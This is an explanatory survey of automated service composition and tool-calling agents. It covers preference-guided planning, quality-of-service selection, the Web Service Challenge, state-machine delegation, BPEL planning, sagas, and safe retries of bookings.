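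Preferences can also concern the order of events. Lara, for example, would rather not buy a plane ticket until she has a hotel. Users can prefer certain services too, such as a ticket seller that offers a particular group of airlines. The system can therefore choose among services while it composes them, without a separate matching step.

The program, GologPref, scores each unfinished composition on the assumption that the remaining steps will go as well as possible for the user. It keeps extending the composition with the best score until the one with the best score is already finished. No alternative can be better, because a composition's real score can never be better than its optimistic one. Sohrabi and colleagues proved that GologPref always finds a best composition if every loop in the procedure has a limit.

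They tested GologPref on trips from Toronto to Chicago for three kinds of traveller. One of them, Jack, a student with little money, stayed with friends, walked around the city and took an economy flight with one stop. Another, Lara, got a direct flight, a hotel that wasn't a Hilton and a car from National. In six tests, GologPref expanded between 27 and 108 partial compositions out of 28,512 and took 2 to 15 seconds. These numbers measure how well the preferences guided the search, but not how much the written procedure reduced it, because all 28,512 combinations already consist of the three bookings that the procedure requires.

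HTN planners gained similar features. Sohrabi and McIlraith built versions that accept preferences about how to split a task, but these guarantee the best result only if they search every possibility. Georgievski and Aiello describe other planners that enforce company policies and government rules, or that favour services users rate highly.

### Less search, more writing

A written procedure can greatly shrink the search. Suppose a trip takes five calls and the catalogue has 1,000 services. There are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five calls. If a procedure fixes the five steps and leaves six services to choose from at each, there are only 6⁵ = 7,776. A good planner would also skip most of the 10¹⁵ sequences, but it has to work out which ones to skip. As McIlraith and Son point out, the worst case doesn't improve, since the procedure's author can leave so many choices open that the interpreter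 has to do ordinary planning.

The resulting plans are also easier to check because they follow steps that a person wrote. Another person can quickly see whether a plan such as "order the medicine, book the scan, update the calendar" is missing anything. Different people can also write the methods separately. A method for arranging a trip can include the task "book a hotel" without specifying how to do it, and the planner combines it with a hotel-booking method that someone else wrote.

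The planner gains this speed by relying on the procedure's author to solve part of the problem, so the author's mistakes can end up in its plans. At the 2000 International Planning Competition, the organisers disqualified SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, because errors in the knowledge written for it led it to produce plans that didn't solve the problems. Georgievski and Aiello recount that researchers then argued over whether giving a planner such knowledge was cheating. That dispute hardly matters to someone who only wants a trip booked, but a faulty procedure will give them a faulty plan even if the planner follows it correctly.

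Written procedures also fail on requests that their authors didn't foresee. The travel procedure offers a flight or a car. If the flight is too expensive and the user can't drive, the interpreter reports failure, even if the catalogue has a service that sells train tickets. Unlike a failure of forward chaining, this failure doesn't show that the catalogue has no solution. The order construct helps only if a step already in the procedure has an unmet precondition, and it can't add a means of transport that the author left out.

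Sirin and colleagues suggest that when SHOP2 cannot split a task any further, it could ask a person or another program how to do so. *ChatHTN* (2025) does this with a language model. If no method applies, the planner asks ChatGPT for a list of actions that would carry out the task, then adds a task to verify the result. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) extends the system to keep what it learns as new methods. The paper calls the need for a complete and correct set of methods "a major stumbling block" for HTN planning.

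### Skill files for language-model agents

People now write procedures for language models too. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced *skills*, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent finds and loads when a task calls for them. Golog and SHOP2 can only produce plans that the written procedure allows, but an agent can depart from a skill's instructions, which are ordinary prose. This makes unforeseen requests less of a problem, though the agent may also skip an important step.

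In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but agents did worse with skills on 13 of the tasks. Li and colleagues traced the failures they examined to skills that prescribed a single correct procedure without stating when it applied or offering a simpler fallback. Agents that first wrote their own skills did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than agents with none, partly because they often failed to find what they had written when they needed it.

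Other studies found smaller benefits. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with skills and 59.1% without, but in only 55.9% with workflows saved from earlier runs, which tended to preserve failed attempts and irrelevant details. The skills helped mainly by specifying which steps and checks to perform, and seldom by supplying facts that the model lacked. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) found almost no benefit for an agent that solved hacking puzzles with tools that returned strictly checked results. It argues that the tools' quick, precise feedback already corrected the agent's procedure. Many booking and payment services give no such feedback until they have acted, so a written procedure is likely to be more useful there.

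## Choosing the shortest, fastest or cheapest composition

One request can have many valid compositions. If a workflow has ten steps and ten services can perform each step, there are 10¹⁰ possible compositions, and a large catalogue may offer several workflows. These compositions all return what the user asked for, but they differ in *quality of service* (QoS), which includes price, response time and reliability. To compare them, a program must calculate the quality of each composition from the quality of its services.

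### Adding up quality

The rule for combining values depends on the property. In this invented example, a composition calls two services, A and B.

| Property | A | B | Rule | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, one after the other | 100 ms | 50 ms | Add | 150 ms |
| Response time, at the same time | 100 ms | 50 ms | Take the longest | 100 ms |
| Price | 2 cents | 3 cents | Add | 5 cents |
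| Reliability (probability that a call succeeds) | 0.99 | 0.95 | Multiply | 0.94 |
| Throughput (requests handled per second) | 1,000 | 200 | Take the lowest | 200 |
| Reputation (users' ratings) | 4 | 5 | Average | 4.5 |

The fraud check of Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues, which starts from an IP address and a merchant code, uses both rules for response time. Its best composition has four services and takes 410 ms:

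| Service | Starts at | Takes | Finishes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0 ms | 70 ms | 70 ms |
| Transaction (needs the payment) | 70 ms | 130 ms | 200 ms |
| Free location service | 0 ms | 180 ms | 180 ms |
| Fraud predictor (needs the transaction and the location) | 200 ms | 210 ms | 410 ms |

Another payment service delivers its result after 80 ms, which would delay the transaction and the predictor and raise the total from 410 ms to 420 ms. A premium location service would supply the location after 60 ms, including 20 ms to fetch the client ID it needs, instead of after 180 ms. But the total would stay at 410 ms, because the predictor would still have to wait for the transaction, and the composition would need a fifth service. The chain of services that determines the total time, here payment, transaction and predictor, is called the *critical path*. Replacing a service with a faster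 one reduces the total time only if that service is on the critical path.

These rules use one number per service, often an average of past calls, which can underestimate how long parallel services take. Suppose two parallel services each take 100 ms half the time and 200 ms the other half. Each averages 150 ms, so the rule predicts 150 ms for the pair. But if their delays are independent, both take 100 ms in only a quarter of runs. The pair takes 200 ms in the rest, so it averages 175 ms.

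Researchers have also disagreed about the rules. *Quality Driven Web Services Composition* (Zeng, Benatallah and colleagues, 2003) counts only services on the critical path when calculating reliability. For the fraud check, this would ignore the location service, although the predictor can't run without it. *Combining Global Optimization with Local Selection for Efficient QoS-aware Service Composition* (Alrifai and Risse, 2009) multiplies the reliabilities of all the services, which suits this case better.

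### Filling the slots of a fixed workflow

If a person has already written the workflow, the program only has to pick a service for each step. The simplest method, *local selection*, scores the candidates for each step separately and takes the best. Seconds and cents aren't comparable, so the program first rescales each value to run from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. For time and price, the formula is:

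scaled value = (highest − value) / (highest − lowest)

The score is the sum of the scaled values, each multiplied by a weight that the user chooses.

Zeng (2003), in *Dynamic Web Services Composition*, explains how this can waste money. A trip planner searches for tourist attractions while it books a flight, and the booking always takes longer. Suppose the booking takes ten seconds, two services can search for attractions, and the user gives time a weight of 0.6 and price a weight of 0.4:

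| Attraction search | Time | Price | Scaled time | Scaled price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast service | 2 s | 6 cents | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheap service | 8 s | 1 cent | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Local selection picks the fast service, but both services finish before the flight booking does, so the user pays five cents more and waits just as long. Local selection also can't keep a whole trip within a budget, because it chooses the service for each step separately.

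*Global selection* chooses all the services together. Zeng and colleagues write the choice as an *integer program*, a set of linear conditions on variables that must be whole numbers. The variable yᵢⱼ is 1 if service *i* carries out step *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A solver looks for the values that give the whole composition the best score while meeting conditions such as these:

- Σᵢ yᵢⱼ = 1 for every step *j*, so each step gets exactly one service;
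- Σⱼ Σᵢ cᵢⱼ yᵢⱼ ≤ B, where cᵢⱼ is the price of using service *i* for step *j* and B is the budget;
- xₖ ≥ xⱼ + pⱼ whenever step *k* follows step *j*, where *x* is a step's starting time and *p* its duration.

Multiplying reliabilities is not a linear operation, but the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the solver can use logarithms instead.

Zeng and colleagues compared global and local selection on a 20-step workflow, running it 12 times with each method. Global selection averaged 6,627 seconds and $1,191 per run, while local selection averaged 9,306 seconds and $1,753. They had built the workflow by adding random steps to a trip planner, so the savings with real services could be quite different. Global selection added little computing time, taking 1.6 seconds instead of 0.7 for 40 steps with 40 candidates each. *QoS-Aware Middleware for Web Services Composition* (2004) presents the group's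 later system, AgFlow, which offers both methods.

With a budget, global selection is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and the solver's time can grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Alrifai and Risse reduce the work by dividing each overall limit among the steps, so a €10 limit for a trip might become €6 for the flight service and €4 for the hotel service. An integer program chooses these smaller limits from a few levels per step, and each step then takes its best-scoring candidate within them. For 10 steps with 2,000 candidates each and three overall limits, the ordinary integer program has 20,000 variables, while theirs has 300 if it uses ten levels for each limit at each step.

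Alrifai and Risse's method produced compositions that averaged more than 96% of the best possible score in tests on artificial data and on measurements of 2,500 real services. It can miss the best composition because it rejects any service that exceeds its own limit, even if savings elsewhere would have made up for the excess. They consider this acceptable because quality figures are only approximate, so finding the exact optimum isn't worth a long wait.

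### Finding the workflow and the services together

These integer programs can only assign services to the steps of an existing workflow. They could choose between the two payment services in the fraud check, but they could not add a step to fetch a client ID. Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues choose the steps and the services together. They build a service match graph by forward chaining, then find the shortest possible total time with a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and records, for each input, the earliest time any service can supply it.

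Several compositions may share the best time, as the two 410 ms versions of the fraud check do. Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues prefer the one with the fewest services, which is easier to run, monitor and debug. But finding it is NP-hard. Their proof uses *set cover*, a problem that mathematicians already knew to be NP-hard: given a list of items and several sets of those items, find the fewest sets that together contain every item. A program can quickly turn any set-cover problem into a composition problem:

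1. Create a final service with one input for each item.
2. For each set, create a service that needs no inputs and returns exactly the items in that set.
3. Ask for the fewest services that together supply all the final service's inputs.

The services in the smallest composition correspond to the fewest sets that cover every element, so a fast method for finding that composition would also solve set cover quickly. Finding the cheapest composition is at least as hard, because if every service costs one cent, the cheapest composition is the one with the fewest services.

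A small example shows why an obvious shortcut fails. Suppose a service that writes trip summaries needs a flight, a hotel, a car, a forecast, a list of events and a map, and three services can supply them:

- A returns the flight, the hotel and the car;
- B returns the forecast, the events and the map;
- C returns the hotel, the car, the forecast and the events.

A program that always picks the service supplying the most items still missing starts with C, then needs A for the flight and B for the map, even though A and B alone would be enough.

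Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues make large cases manageable by shrinking the graph before they search it. Like the group's match-graph system described earlier, their program drops services that contribute nothing to the goal and merges interchangeable ones, provided that their quality is also the same. It also uses quality to shrink the graph in two other ways:

- it removes services that are too slow to be part of a composition with the best time, such as the 80 ms payment service, since the transaction has to start by 70 ms;
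- it replaces *dominated* services. One service dominates another if it is at least as good in the inputs it needs, the outputs it returns and its quality, and better in at least one of these.

The program then runs a quick search, which favours services that supply many missing inputs, and uses the remaining time for an exhaustive search. The table gives results for five test catalogues when the aim was the best response time. Search times are cumulative, so the time for the exhaustive search includes the time for the quick one.

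| Services in catalogue | In the graph | After pruning | Quick search | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 572 | 81 | 21 | 5 services, 0.6 s | 5 services, 0.6 s |
| 4,129 | 141 | 57 | 20 services, 1.0 s | 20 services, 1.6 s |
| 8,138 | 154 | 15 | 10 services, 2.6 s | 10 services, 2.6 s |
| 8,301 | 331 | 160 | 40 services, 7.8 s | Unfinished after 5 minutes |
| 15,211 | 238 | 126 | 32 services, 2.9 s | 32 services, 25.0 s |

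In the worst case, the number of compositions in a graph of *n* services grows as 3^(n/3), which is about 3 × 10²⁵ for 160 services. The exhaustive search ran out of time on the 160-service graph but took only 25 seconds on the 126-service graph, where the formula gives about 10²⁰ compositions. Most real searches therefore stay far from the worst case.

### The Web Service Challenge

The five catalogues come from the Web Service Challenge, an annual contest for composition programs that began in 2005. Bleul, Weise and Geihs (2008), who ran the 2008 contest, describe it in *The Web Service Challenge*. Each program loaded a file of service descriptions and an ontology, then received a request listing the available inputs and the wanted outputs. It had to return one or more compositions in WSBPEL, a standard workflow language. A checker confirmed that each composition could run and produce the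 wanted outputs.

The contest had three test sets, each worth up to 18 points. A program earned six points for finding a composition with the fewest services, six for the fewest steps (services that run in parallel count as one step), and up to six for speed. All the programs ran on the same model of laptop, with 15 minutes for the whole contest. Tsinghua University won among eight teams with 46 points, ahead of the University of Groningen with 38 and Pennsylvania State University with 24.

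On the third test set, the top two programs returned different kinds of answer:

| Team | Services | Steps | Time to compose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | 46 | 7 | 0.4 s |
| Groningen | 37 | 17 | 242 s |

Each answer was the best possible on one measure. If every call took one second and cost one cent, Tsinghua's composition would run in 7 seconds for 46 cents, and Groningen's in 17 seconds for 37 cents. Which is better depends on how much a second is worth to the user.

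Later contests also judged compositions on response time and throughput. In 2010, the top three programs all found the best values for both properties in all five catalogues, taking less than a second per catalogue. For the largest catalogue, the winner's composition had 32 services, while the other two programs' compositions each had 4,772. For the catalogue of 8,301 services, a later program by Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues used 40 services where the winner had used 73, but it took 16 seconds instead of 0.16. If each service worked 99% of the time, the smaller composition would succeed in 67% of runs and the larger in 48%.

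All this data was artificial. Bleul and colleagues wrote that their 2008 test sets closely resembled real industrial systems, but they published no comparison. Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues suspected that the 2009 and 2010 catalogues were too alike, because one random model had generated them all. On those catalogues, the quick search usually did as well as the exhaustive one. On five catalogues that they generated themselves, the exhaustive search found compositions about 16% smaller on average than the quick search did, including one with 12 services instead of 24.

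The 2008 generator created solutions and then added misleading services around them, so every request had an answer and every description used the same ontology correctly. The checker examined the compositions without calling any services. The contest therefore tested how well programs search, but not whether providers would write such descriptions, whether the calls would work, or whether the results would mean what the user intended.

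### Cost and speed when a language model chooses

A tool-calling agent spends time on the model's turns as well as on the services, so cutting the number of turns often saves more time than finding faster services. Suppose an agent runs the fraud check and the model takes two seconds per turn. If it makes one call per turn, the four services take 70 + 180 + 130 + 210 = 590 ms and the model takes eight seconds. If it can request the payment and the location in the same turn, it needs only three turns and saves about two seconds, far more than the 10 ms difference between the payment services.

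*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the cheapest sequence of tools when given all the prices. Each task is part of planning a trip and consists of a fixed series of steps, with one tool for each step. Other tools combine several consecutive steps in one call and cost slightly more or less than the separate tools would. For example, if three steps cost 20, 18 and 22 separately and a combined tool does the first two for 35, the cheapest sequence costs 57 instead of 60.

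| Model | Found the cheapest sequence, five steps | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 90.3% |

GPT-4o completed almost as many tasks as GPT-5 but rarely did so at the lowest cost, so a test that measures only completion would not show most of the difference between them. On the hardest tasks with fixed prices, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence less than 75% of the time. When prices changed partway through, that fell to about 35%. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so this drop is more informative than the scores.

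The problem is easy for an ordinary program. If there is a combined tool for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, there are only 15 ways to cover five steps and 127 ways to cover eight, and the program can check them all almost instantly. An agent that can run code could use such a program instead of comparing the sums itself, but it would still need the prices. CostBench supplies them, but the MCP definition of `forecast` shown earlier includes neither a price nor a response time.

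An agent also has to judge whether a tool is worth calling. In *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026) gave GPT-4o questions about events that it could look up in a structured database. With the best set of tools, its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 67.5%, but the average time per question rose from about 8 seconds to 317. On a second task, writing persuasive replies to Reddit posts, planning and search made the models much slower without consistently improving the results. The study used only 60 examples per task and models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents. A 40-fold delay might be acceptable for a one-off research question, but not for a fraud check that has to finish while a customer waits to pay.

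## Handling multi-step services, failures and repair

Most of the methods described so far treat a service as a single call that succeeds. Booking a hotel room takes several steps, and any of them can fail. The customer searches, receives an offer, accepts it and pays, but the hotel may be full, the offer may be too expensive, another customer may take the room first, or the bank may decline the card. If the customer also needs a flight, a failure in one booking changes what the program should do about the other.

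A composition of such services needs branches for the refusals and must call each service's operations in an order the service accepts. Signatures contain little of this information. The signature of `accept_offer` might list an offer number as its input but not the offer's ten-minute time limit.

### Services as state machines

In *Automatic Composition of E-services That Export Their Behavior* (2003), Berardi, Calvanese and colleagues describe each service as a *finite state machine*, a fixed set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. The client describes the service it wants, called the *target*, as another state machine with the same actions. The target is only a description, so whenever the client picks an action, the composition delegates it to an existing service whose current state allows that action.

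Their example is a service for finding and playing songs. The client searches by author or title, listens to a song and can then search again. One existing service handles searches by author and another by title. In the version below, the title service also accepts searches by author, but after an author search it can only show the lyrics.

| Machine | State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
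| Target | Ready | Search by author or by title | Found |
| Target | Found | Listen | Ready |
| Author service | Ready | Search by author | Found |
| Author service | Found | Listen | Ready |
| Title service | Ready | Search by title | Found |
| Title service | Ready | Search by author | Lyrics |
| Title service | Found | Listen | Ready |
| Title service | Lyrics | Read the lyrics | Ready |

Suppose the client searches by author. Both services can do this, but if the composition picks the title service, neither can play the song afterwards. The mistake becomes apparent one step later in this example, but it may take many steps in larger ones.

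A composition exists if the services can *simulate* the target, which means that they can match every action the client might choose, however long the conversation lasts. Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2008), in *A lower bound on web services composition*, define this precisely. Write t ⪯ (s₁, …, sₙ) if services in the states s₁, …, sₙ can simulate the target from its state *t*. Then for every action *a* that takes the target from *t* to t′, there must be a service *i* that *a* takes from sᵢ to some state sᵢ′, such that

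t′ ⪯ (s₁, …, sᵢ′, …, sₙ)

The other services stay where they are. Since the definition refers to itself, a program starts by assuming that every combination of states works and then deletes those that don't:

1. List every combination of a target state with one state of each service.
2. Delete the combinations in which the client may stop but some service is still partway through a task.
3. Delete any combination in which the client could choose an action that no service can perform without ending up in a deleted combination.
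4. Repeat step 3 until it deletes nothing more. A composition exists if the starting combination is still on the list.

The song example has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. The client may stop whenever the target is Ready, so step 2 deletes the five combinations in which the target is Ready but one or both services are not. Step 3 deletes four more, including the one in which the client wants to listen and the title service can only show lyrics. Three remain:

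| Target | Author service | Title service | What the composition does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Ready | Ready | Sends author searches to the author service and title searches to the title service |
| Found | Found | Ready | Sends "listen" to the author service |
| Found | Ready | Found | Sends "listen" to the title service |

This table is the finished composition. Sardina and De Giacomo, in *Composition of ConGolog Programs*, call the program that carries it out a *delegator*. When the client picks an action, the delegator gives it to any service that keeps the system within the remaining combinations. It never has to undo a choice, because each of those combinations has a suitable service for every action the client may pick next. They also apply the idea to programs with infinitely many states, where the problem is undecidable and the deletions may never end.

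### The cost of delegation

Berardi and colleagues originally solved the problem by translating it into a formula in a logic for reasoning about programs. A composition exists exactly when the formula can be true, and a solver that finds a way to make it true also produces the composition. This takes exponential time at worst, and the composition may be exponentially larger than the machines it combines.

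Muscholl and Walukiewicz proved that no method can avoid exponential time in every case. Their proof builds services that imitate a computer with limited memory, using two services for each memory cell. When a step of the computation involves a choice, the delegator makes it by picking one of the two services. Deciding whether a composition exists is then as hard as predicting what the computer will do. The upper and lower bounds together make the problem *EXPTIME-complete*. Researchers have proved that EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, but they only believe this of PSPACE-complete problems such as classical planning.

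The difficulty comes from choosing between services. If every action belongs to only one service, a program can solve the problem in polynomial time by checking each service separately against its own part of the target. This doesn't apply to the song example because both services offer "listen".

*Automatic behavior composition synthesis* (De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardiña, 2013) shows that the time needed to synthesize a composition grows exponentially with the number of services but not with the number of states in each. Two services with ten states each have 100 combinations of states, and doubling the number of states in each service raises this to 400. Ten services with ten states each have 10 billion. Composing a few complicated services is therefore much more manageable than composing many simple ones.

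In Berardi and colleagues' machines, an action always leads to the same next state. This makes them a poor model of booking, because "pay" cannot sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. De Giacomo and colleagues also drop this assumption and allow several possible next states. The delegator sees the result only after the action, and its choices have to work for every possible result.

Another practical problem is that the client must specify the entire target. Pathak, Basu and Honavar argue in *Assembling Composite Web Services from Autonomous Components* that this becomes unmanageable as services grow more complex, and that most systems fail if the available services can't match the target. Their system lets a developer start with a rough target. If no composition exists, it lists the actions that no service could match, so the developer can revise the target and try again. In the song example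 without the author service, it would identify the combination of searching by author and then listening.

### Plans that allow for refusals

A client who wants a trip may not care about the exact conversation, as long as it ends well. *Planning by model checking* starts from a condition on the outcome instead of a complete target. Model checking verifies that a system has some property by exploring all the states it can reach. The planner explores states in the same way to construct a program that has the property.

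Pistore, Traverso and colleagues, in *Automated Synthesis of Executable Web Service Compositions from BPEL4WS Processes*, apply this to services described in BPEL, the Business Process Execution Language. BPEL is a standard language for workflows that call services, with sequences, branches, loops and instructions for handling errors. An *abstract* BPEL process publishes the order of a service's messages without its internal workings, and an *executable* process contains enough detail to run. The method has four steps:

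1. Translate each service's abstract process into a state machine whose actions send messages, receive messages or change something inside the service.
2. Have the developer state the requirement in a formal language called EAGLE.
3. Combine the services into one large machine and search for a controller that makes it meet the requirement.
4. Translate the controller into executable BPEL.

The requirement needs some care. No plan can guarantee that the customer gets both a flight and a hotel, because either may be full. A plan can guarantee "both booked or neither", but so can a plan that does nothing. EAGLE lets the developer state a preference, so the planner has to try for both and may settle for neither only after a refusal. A plan for the trip might look like this:

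```
ask the airline for an offer
    if it refuses: report failure
ask the hotel for an offer
    if it refuses: decline the flight, report failure
show both offers to the customer
    if the customer declines: decline both, report failure
accept both offers, report success
```

This plan works only if each company must honour its offer once the customer accepts. If the hotel can still refuse after the customer has accepted the flight, the plan needs another branch that cancels the flight. If the airline doesn't allow cancellations, no ordering of these calls can guarantee that the customer gets either both bookings or neither.

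The controller observes only the messages that services send, so while the hotel is looking for a room, the controller can't determine whether it has found one. The planner therefore keeps track of all the states that each service might be in, and rules some out when a message arrives. Conformant planning handles missing facts in the same way, but here the plan can branch on the messages received.

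Pistore and colleagues first tested the method on artificial services that each answer a request with success or failure. The composition had to get a success from every service or report a failure. If each service can be waiting, successful or unsuccessful, 20 services have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of states. The planner avoids listing them by using formulas that describe large sets of states at once. It took about 1,000 seconds for 20 services. The tests went up to only eight services when the composition had to alternate between longer conversations with all of them.

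They also tried more realistic cases:

| Composition | Participants | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying furniture from a producer and having a shipper deliver it | 3 | 9.4 s |
| The same purchase, with a bank handling payment | 4 | 75.0 s |
| Handling applications for hazardous-waste sites, in three versions | 5 | 210 to 296 s |

The waste example came from a system the group was building for a private company, and it followed Italian rules on the order in which public offices must act. These compositions are small, but five minutes is short compared with the time a programmer would need. For the basic furniture case, an experienced programmer on the team wrote the BPEL process by hand. Both versions used the same strategy. The generated code was easy to read but twice as long, at 22 kilobytes against 11, mostly because it used a large branch to prepare the customer's offer where the programmer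 had used a few temporary variables.

Data makes the state machines much larger. If a flight and a hotel can each have 1,000 prices, a planner that represents the values has to allow for a million pairs. In *Automated Composition of Web Services by Planning at the Knowledge Level*, Pistore, Marconi and colleagues (2005) instead represent whether each value is known, so the two prices give only four combinations. A planner can still check that the program will have both prices before it adds them, and their experiments found a practical advantage over methods without this representation. In *Automated composition of web services via planning in asynchronous domains*, Bertoli, Pistore and Traverso (2010) later proved that the group's algorithms are correct and complete, so if one finds no composition, none exists for those services and that requirement.

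### Checking a composition before it runs

Model checking can also test compositions written by programmers or other tools. In *Simulation, Verification and Automated Composition of Web Services* (2002), Narayanan and McIlraith translated service descriptions in DAML-S, the predecessor of OWL-S, into Petri nets, the token diagrams that SyPet uses for Java libraries. A safety rule might be that a shop charges a credit card only once per purchase, or doesn't send the goods before the customer pays. The composition is safe if no sequence of steps leads to a state that breaks the rule.

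The same kind of search detects *deadlocks*, states in which nothing further can happen. In an early version of the DAML-S designers' example, a fictitious bookshop, a customer who already had an account got stuck when trying to create a new one. Checking for deadlocks is PSPACE-complete for compositions with loops and NP-complete for those without. It takes polynomial time if there are neither loops nor free choices between steps. Narayanan and McIlraith expect the worst case to matter less for this check than for composition, because the net only has to represent one composite service, not the whole catalogue.

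As with planning, an inaccurate description can make the check give the wrong result. A shop that charges the card again whenever a customer reloads the page will pass if its description omits the repeat charge.

### Repair at run time

A correct composition can still fail when it runs. According to Cugola, Ghezzi and Pinto, a provider may withdraw a service, the network may make it unreachable, or a new version may be incompatible with the old one. A monitor has to detect such problems before they can be repaired. Some are obvious because the service returns an error message or doesn't reply. To detect others, the monitor must compare the actual result with the expected one. For instance, the plan fails if `book_hotel` runs without error but returns a confirmation for the wrong date.

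The repair that takes the least work is to substitute an equivalent service. De Giacomo and colleagues prepare for this by computing a *controller generator*, which keeps every correct choice of service at each step instead of just one. If a service is temporarily unavailable, the delegator picks another of these choices without replanning. If the service is permanently unavailable, the program refines the existing solution instead of starting again.

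Substitution is harder in the middle of a conversation. Suppose the song catalogue has a second author service with the same states and actions. It can replace the first one for the next search. But if the first service fails after finding a song, its replacement is still in the Ready state and can't play anything, so the composition has to repeat the search. That is a minor inconvenience for a song, but a replacement hotel service might no longer have the room or might require a second deposit.

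If substitution fails, the system can plan again from the current state. The new problem has the same actions, but its initial state includes whatever the completed calls have changed. If the flight is already booked, the planner should look for another hotel near the same destination before it considers another flight. The goal may also have to change. If the organisers cancel a conference, a traveller who wanted to attend it no longer needs the hotel.

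Such news can arrive long after the last booking. Bertoli, Kazhamiakin and colleagues (2009), in *Continuous Orchestration of Web Services via Planning*, therefore plan compositions that keep running. The developer ranks the conditions that the composition should maintain, and the plan specifies how to restore the best achievable one after an outside event. For a trip, the best condition might be a valid flight and hotel for the original dates, and the next best a full refund.

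### Undoing completed steps

A database can group several changes into a *transaction*. If one change fails, the database *rolls back* the others as if they had never happened. Transactions seldom work across companies, because an airline won't lock its seats while a customer negotiates with a hotel.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in 1987, the *saga*. A saga is a series of steps T₁, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Each step that may need undoing has a *compensation* Cᵢ, another action that reverses its effect. If step Tₖ₊₁ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

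T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose a travel program books a flight and a hotel and then charges the customer's card, which the bank declines.

| Order | Call | Result | Compensations still to run if a later step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `book_flight` | Flight booked | Cancel flight |
| 2 | `book_hotel` | Room booked | Cancel hotel, then flight |
| 3 | `charge_card` | Declined | Cancel hotel, then flight |
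| 4 | `cancel_hotel` | Room released | Cancel flight |
| 5 | `cancel_flight` | Seat released | None |

The order of cancellation matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the hotel gave a discount because the customer had a flight, cancelling the flight first could make the hotel charge the full rate before the program cancels the room.

BPEL supports this directly. A programmer attaches a compensation to each part of the process, and the `compensate` instruction runs those of the completed parts, by default in reverse order. With the details of the messages left out, the trip looks like this:

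```xml
<scope name="trip">
  <faultHandlers>
    <catchAll><compensate/></catchAll>
  </faultHandlers>
  <sequence>
    <scope name="flight">
      <compensationHandler>
        <invoke operation="cancel_flight"/>
      </compensationHandler>
      <invoke operation="book_flight"/>
    </scope>
    <scope name="hotel">
      <compensationHandler>
        <invoke operation="cancel_hotel"/>
      </compensationHandler>
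      <invoke operation="book_hotel"/>
    </scope>
    <invoke operation="charge_card"/>
  </sequence>
</scope>
```

Compensation is weaker than rollback. Other customers could not buy the seat while the saga held it, and the airline may keep a cancellation fee. A compensation can also fail, and the system then has to keep retrying it or ask a person to resolve the problem.

Some actions have no compensation. A program can't unsend an e-mail, take back confidential data that someone has read, or restore a deleted file that has no backup. It can send an apology or a correction, but the effect remains. Buying a non-refundable ticket is another such action, since cancelling it frees the seat without returning the money.

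A composition should therefore run irreversible steps as late as possible. In the trip above, the confirmation e-mail should go out only after the card payment succeeds. A composition can manage one irreversible step that may fail if every earlier step can be undone and every later step is certain to succeed eventually. It can't guarantee a clean outcome with two such steps. If the flight and the hotel are both non-refundable and either booking may fail, the program could book one and then fail to book the other, leaving the customer to pay for half a trip. Either the program must be able to hold one of them temporarily, or the customer must accept the risk.

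### Why a retry can book twice

Many failures are temporary, so a program can often recover by repeating the call. This is safe for `forecast` but not for `book_hotel`. Suppose the program sends a booking request and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, the hotel's server may have received it and crashed before booking, or the hotel may have made the booking and its reply got lost. The program can't tell which of these happened. A retry is right in the first two cases but books a second room in the third. If 1% of calls time out and the hotel has already made the booking in half of those cases, automatic retries will produce about 50 duplicate bookings in every 10,000 calls.

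Checking for an existing booking before retrying helps, but it doesn't rule out a duplicate, because a slow first request may still arrive after the check. The program may also be unable to cancel the first booking, since the booking number was in the lost reply.

A better remedy is for the program to create a unique request number and send it with every attempt. The service stores each number with its result. If the number arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of making another booking. The call is then safe to repeat, which is what MCP's `idempotentHint` declares. This works only if the service supports request numbers, so a program that composes other companies' services cannot add the protection by itself.

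### What tool-calling agents do when a call fails

A tool-calling agent can respond to a refusal without a branch written for it in advance, because the model chooses the next step based on the error message. If a service rejects a departure date because it is not in the future, the model can correct the date. If the hotel is full, it can search for another or ask the customer. This is an advantage over a BPEL process, which can respond only to the failures that its author or planner considered.

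When conditions change partway through a task, finding a plan that works is easier than finding a good one. In the 2025 CostBench test described earlier, GPT-5 was much worse at finding the cheapest sequence of tools when prices changed partway through. An agent that recovers from a failure may likewise produce a valid trip that costs more than necessary.

The basic agent loop also misses some failures. An error message is easy to notice, but a booking for the wrong date looks like a success unless the model compares the confirmation with the request. For details such as dates, names and prices, a separate check in ordinary code is more reliable because it can compare them exactly.

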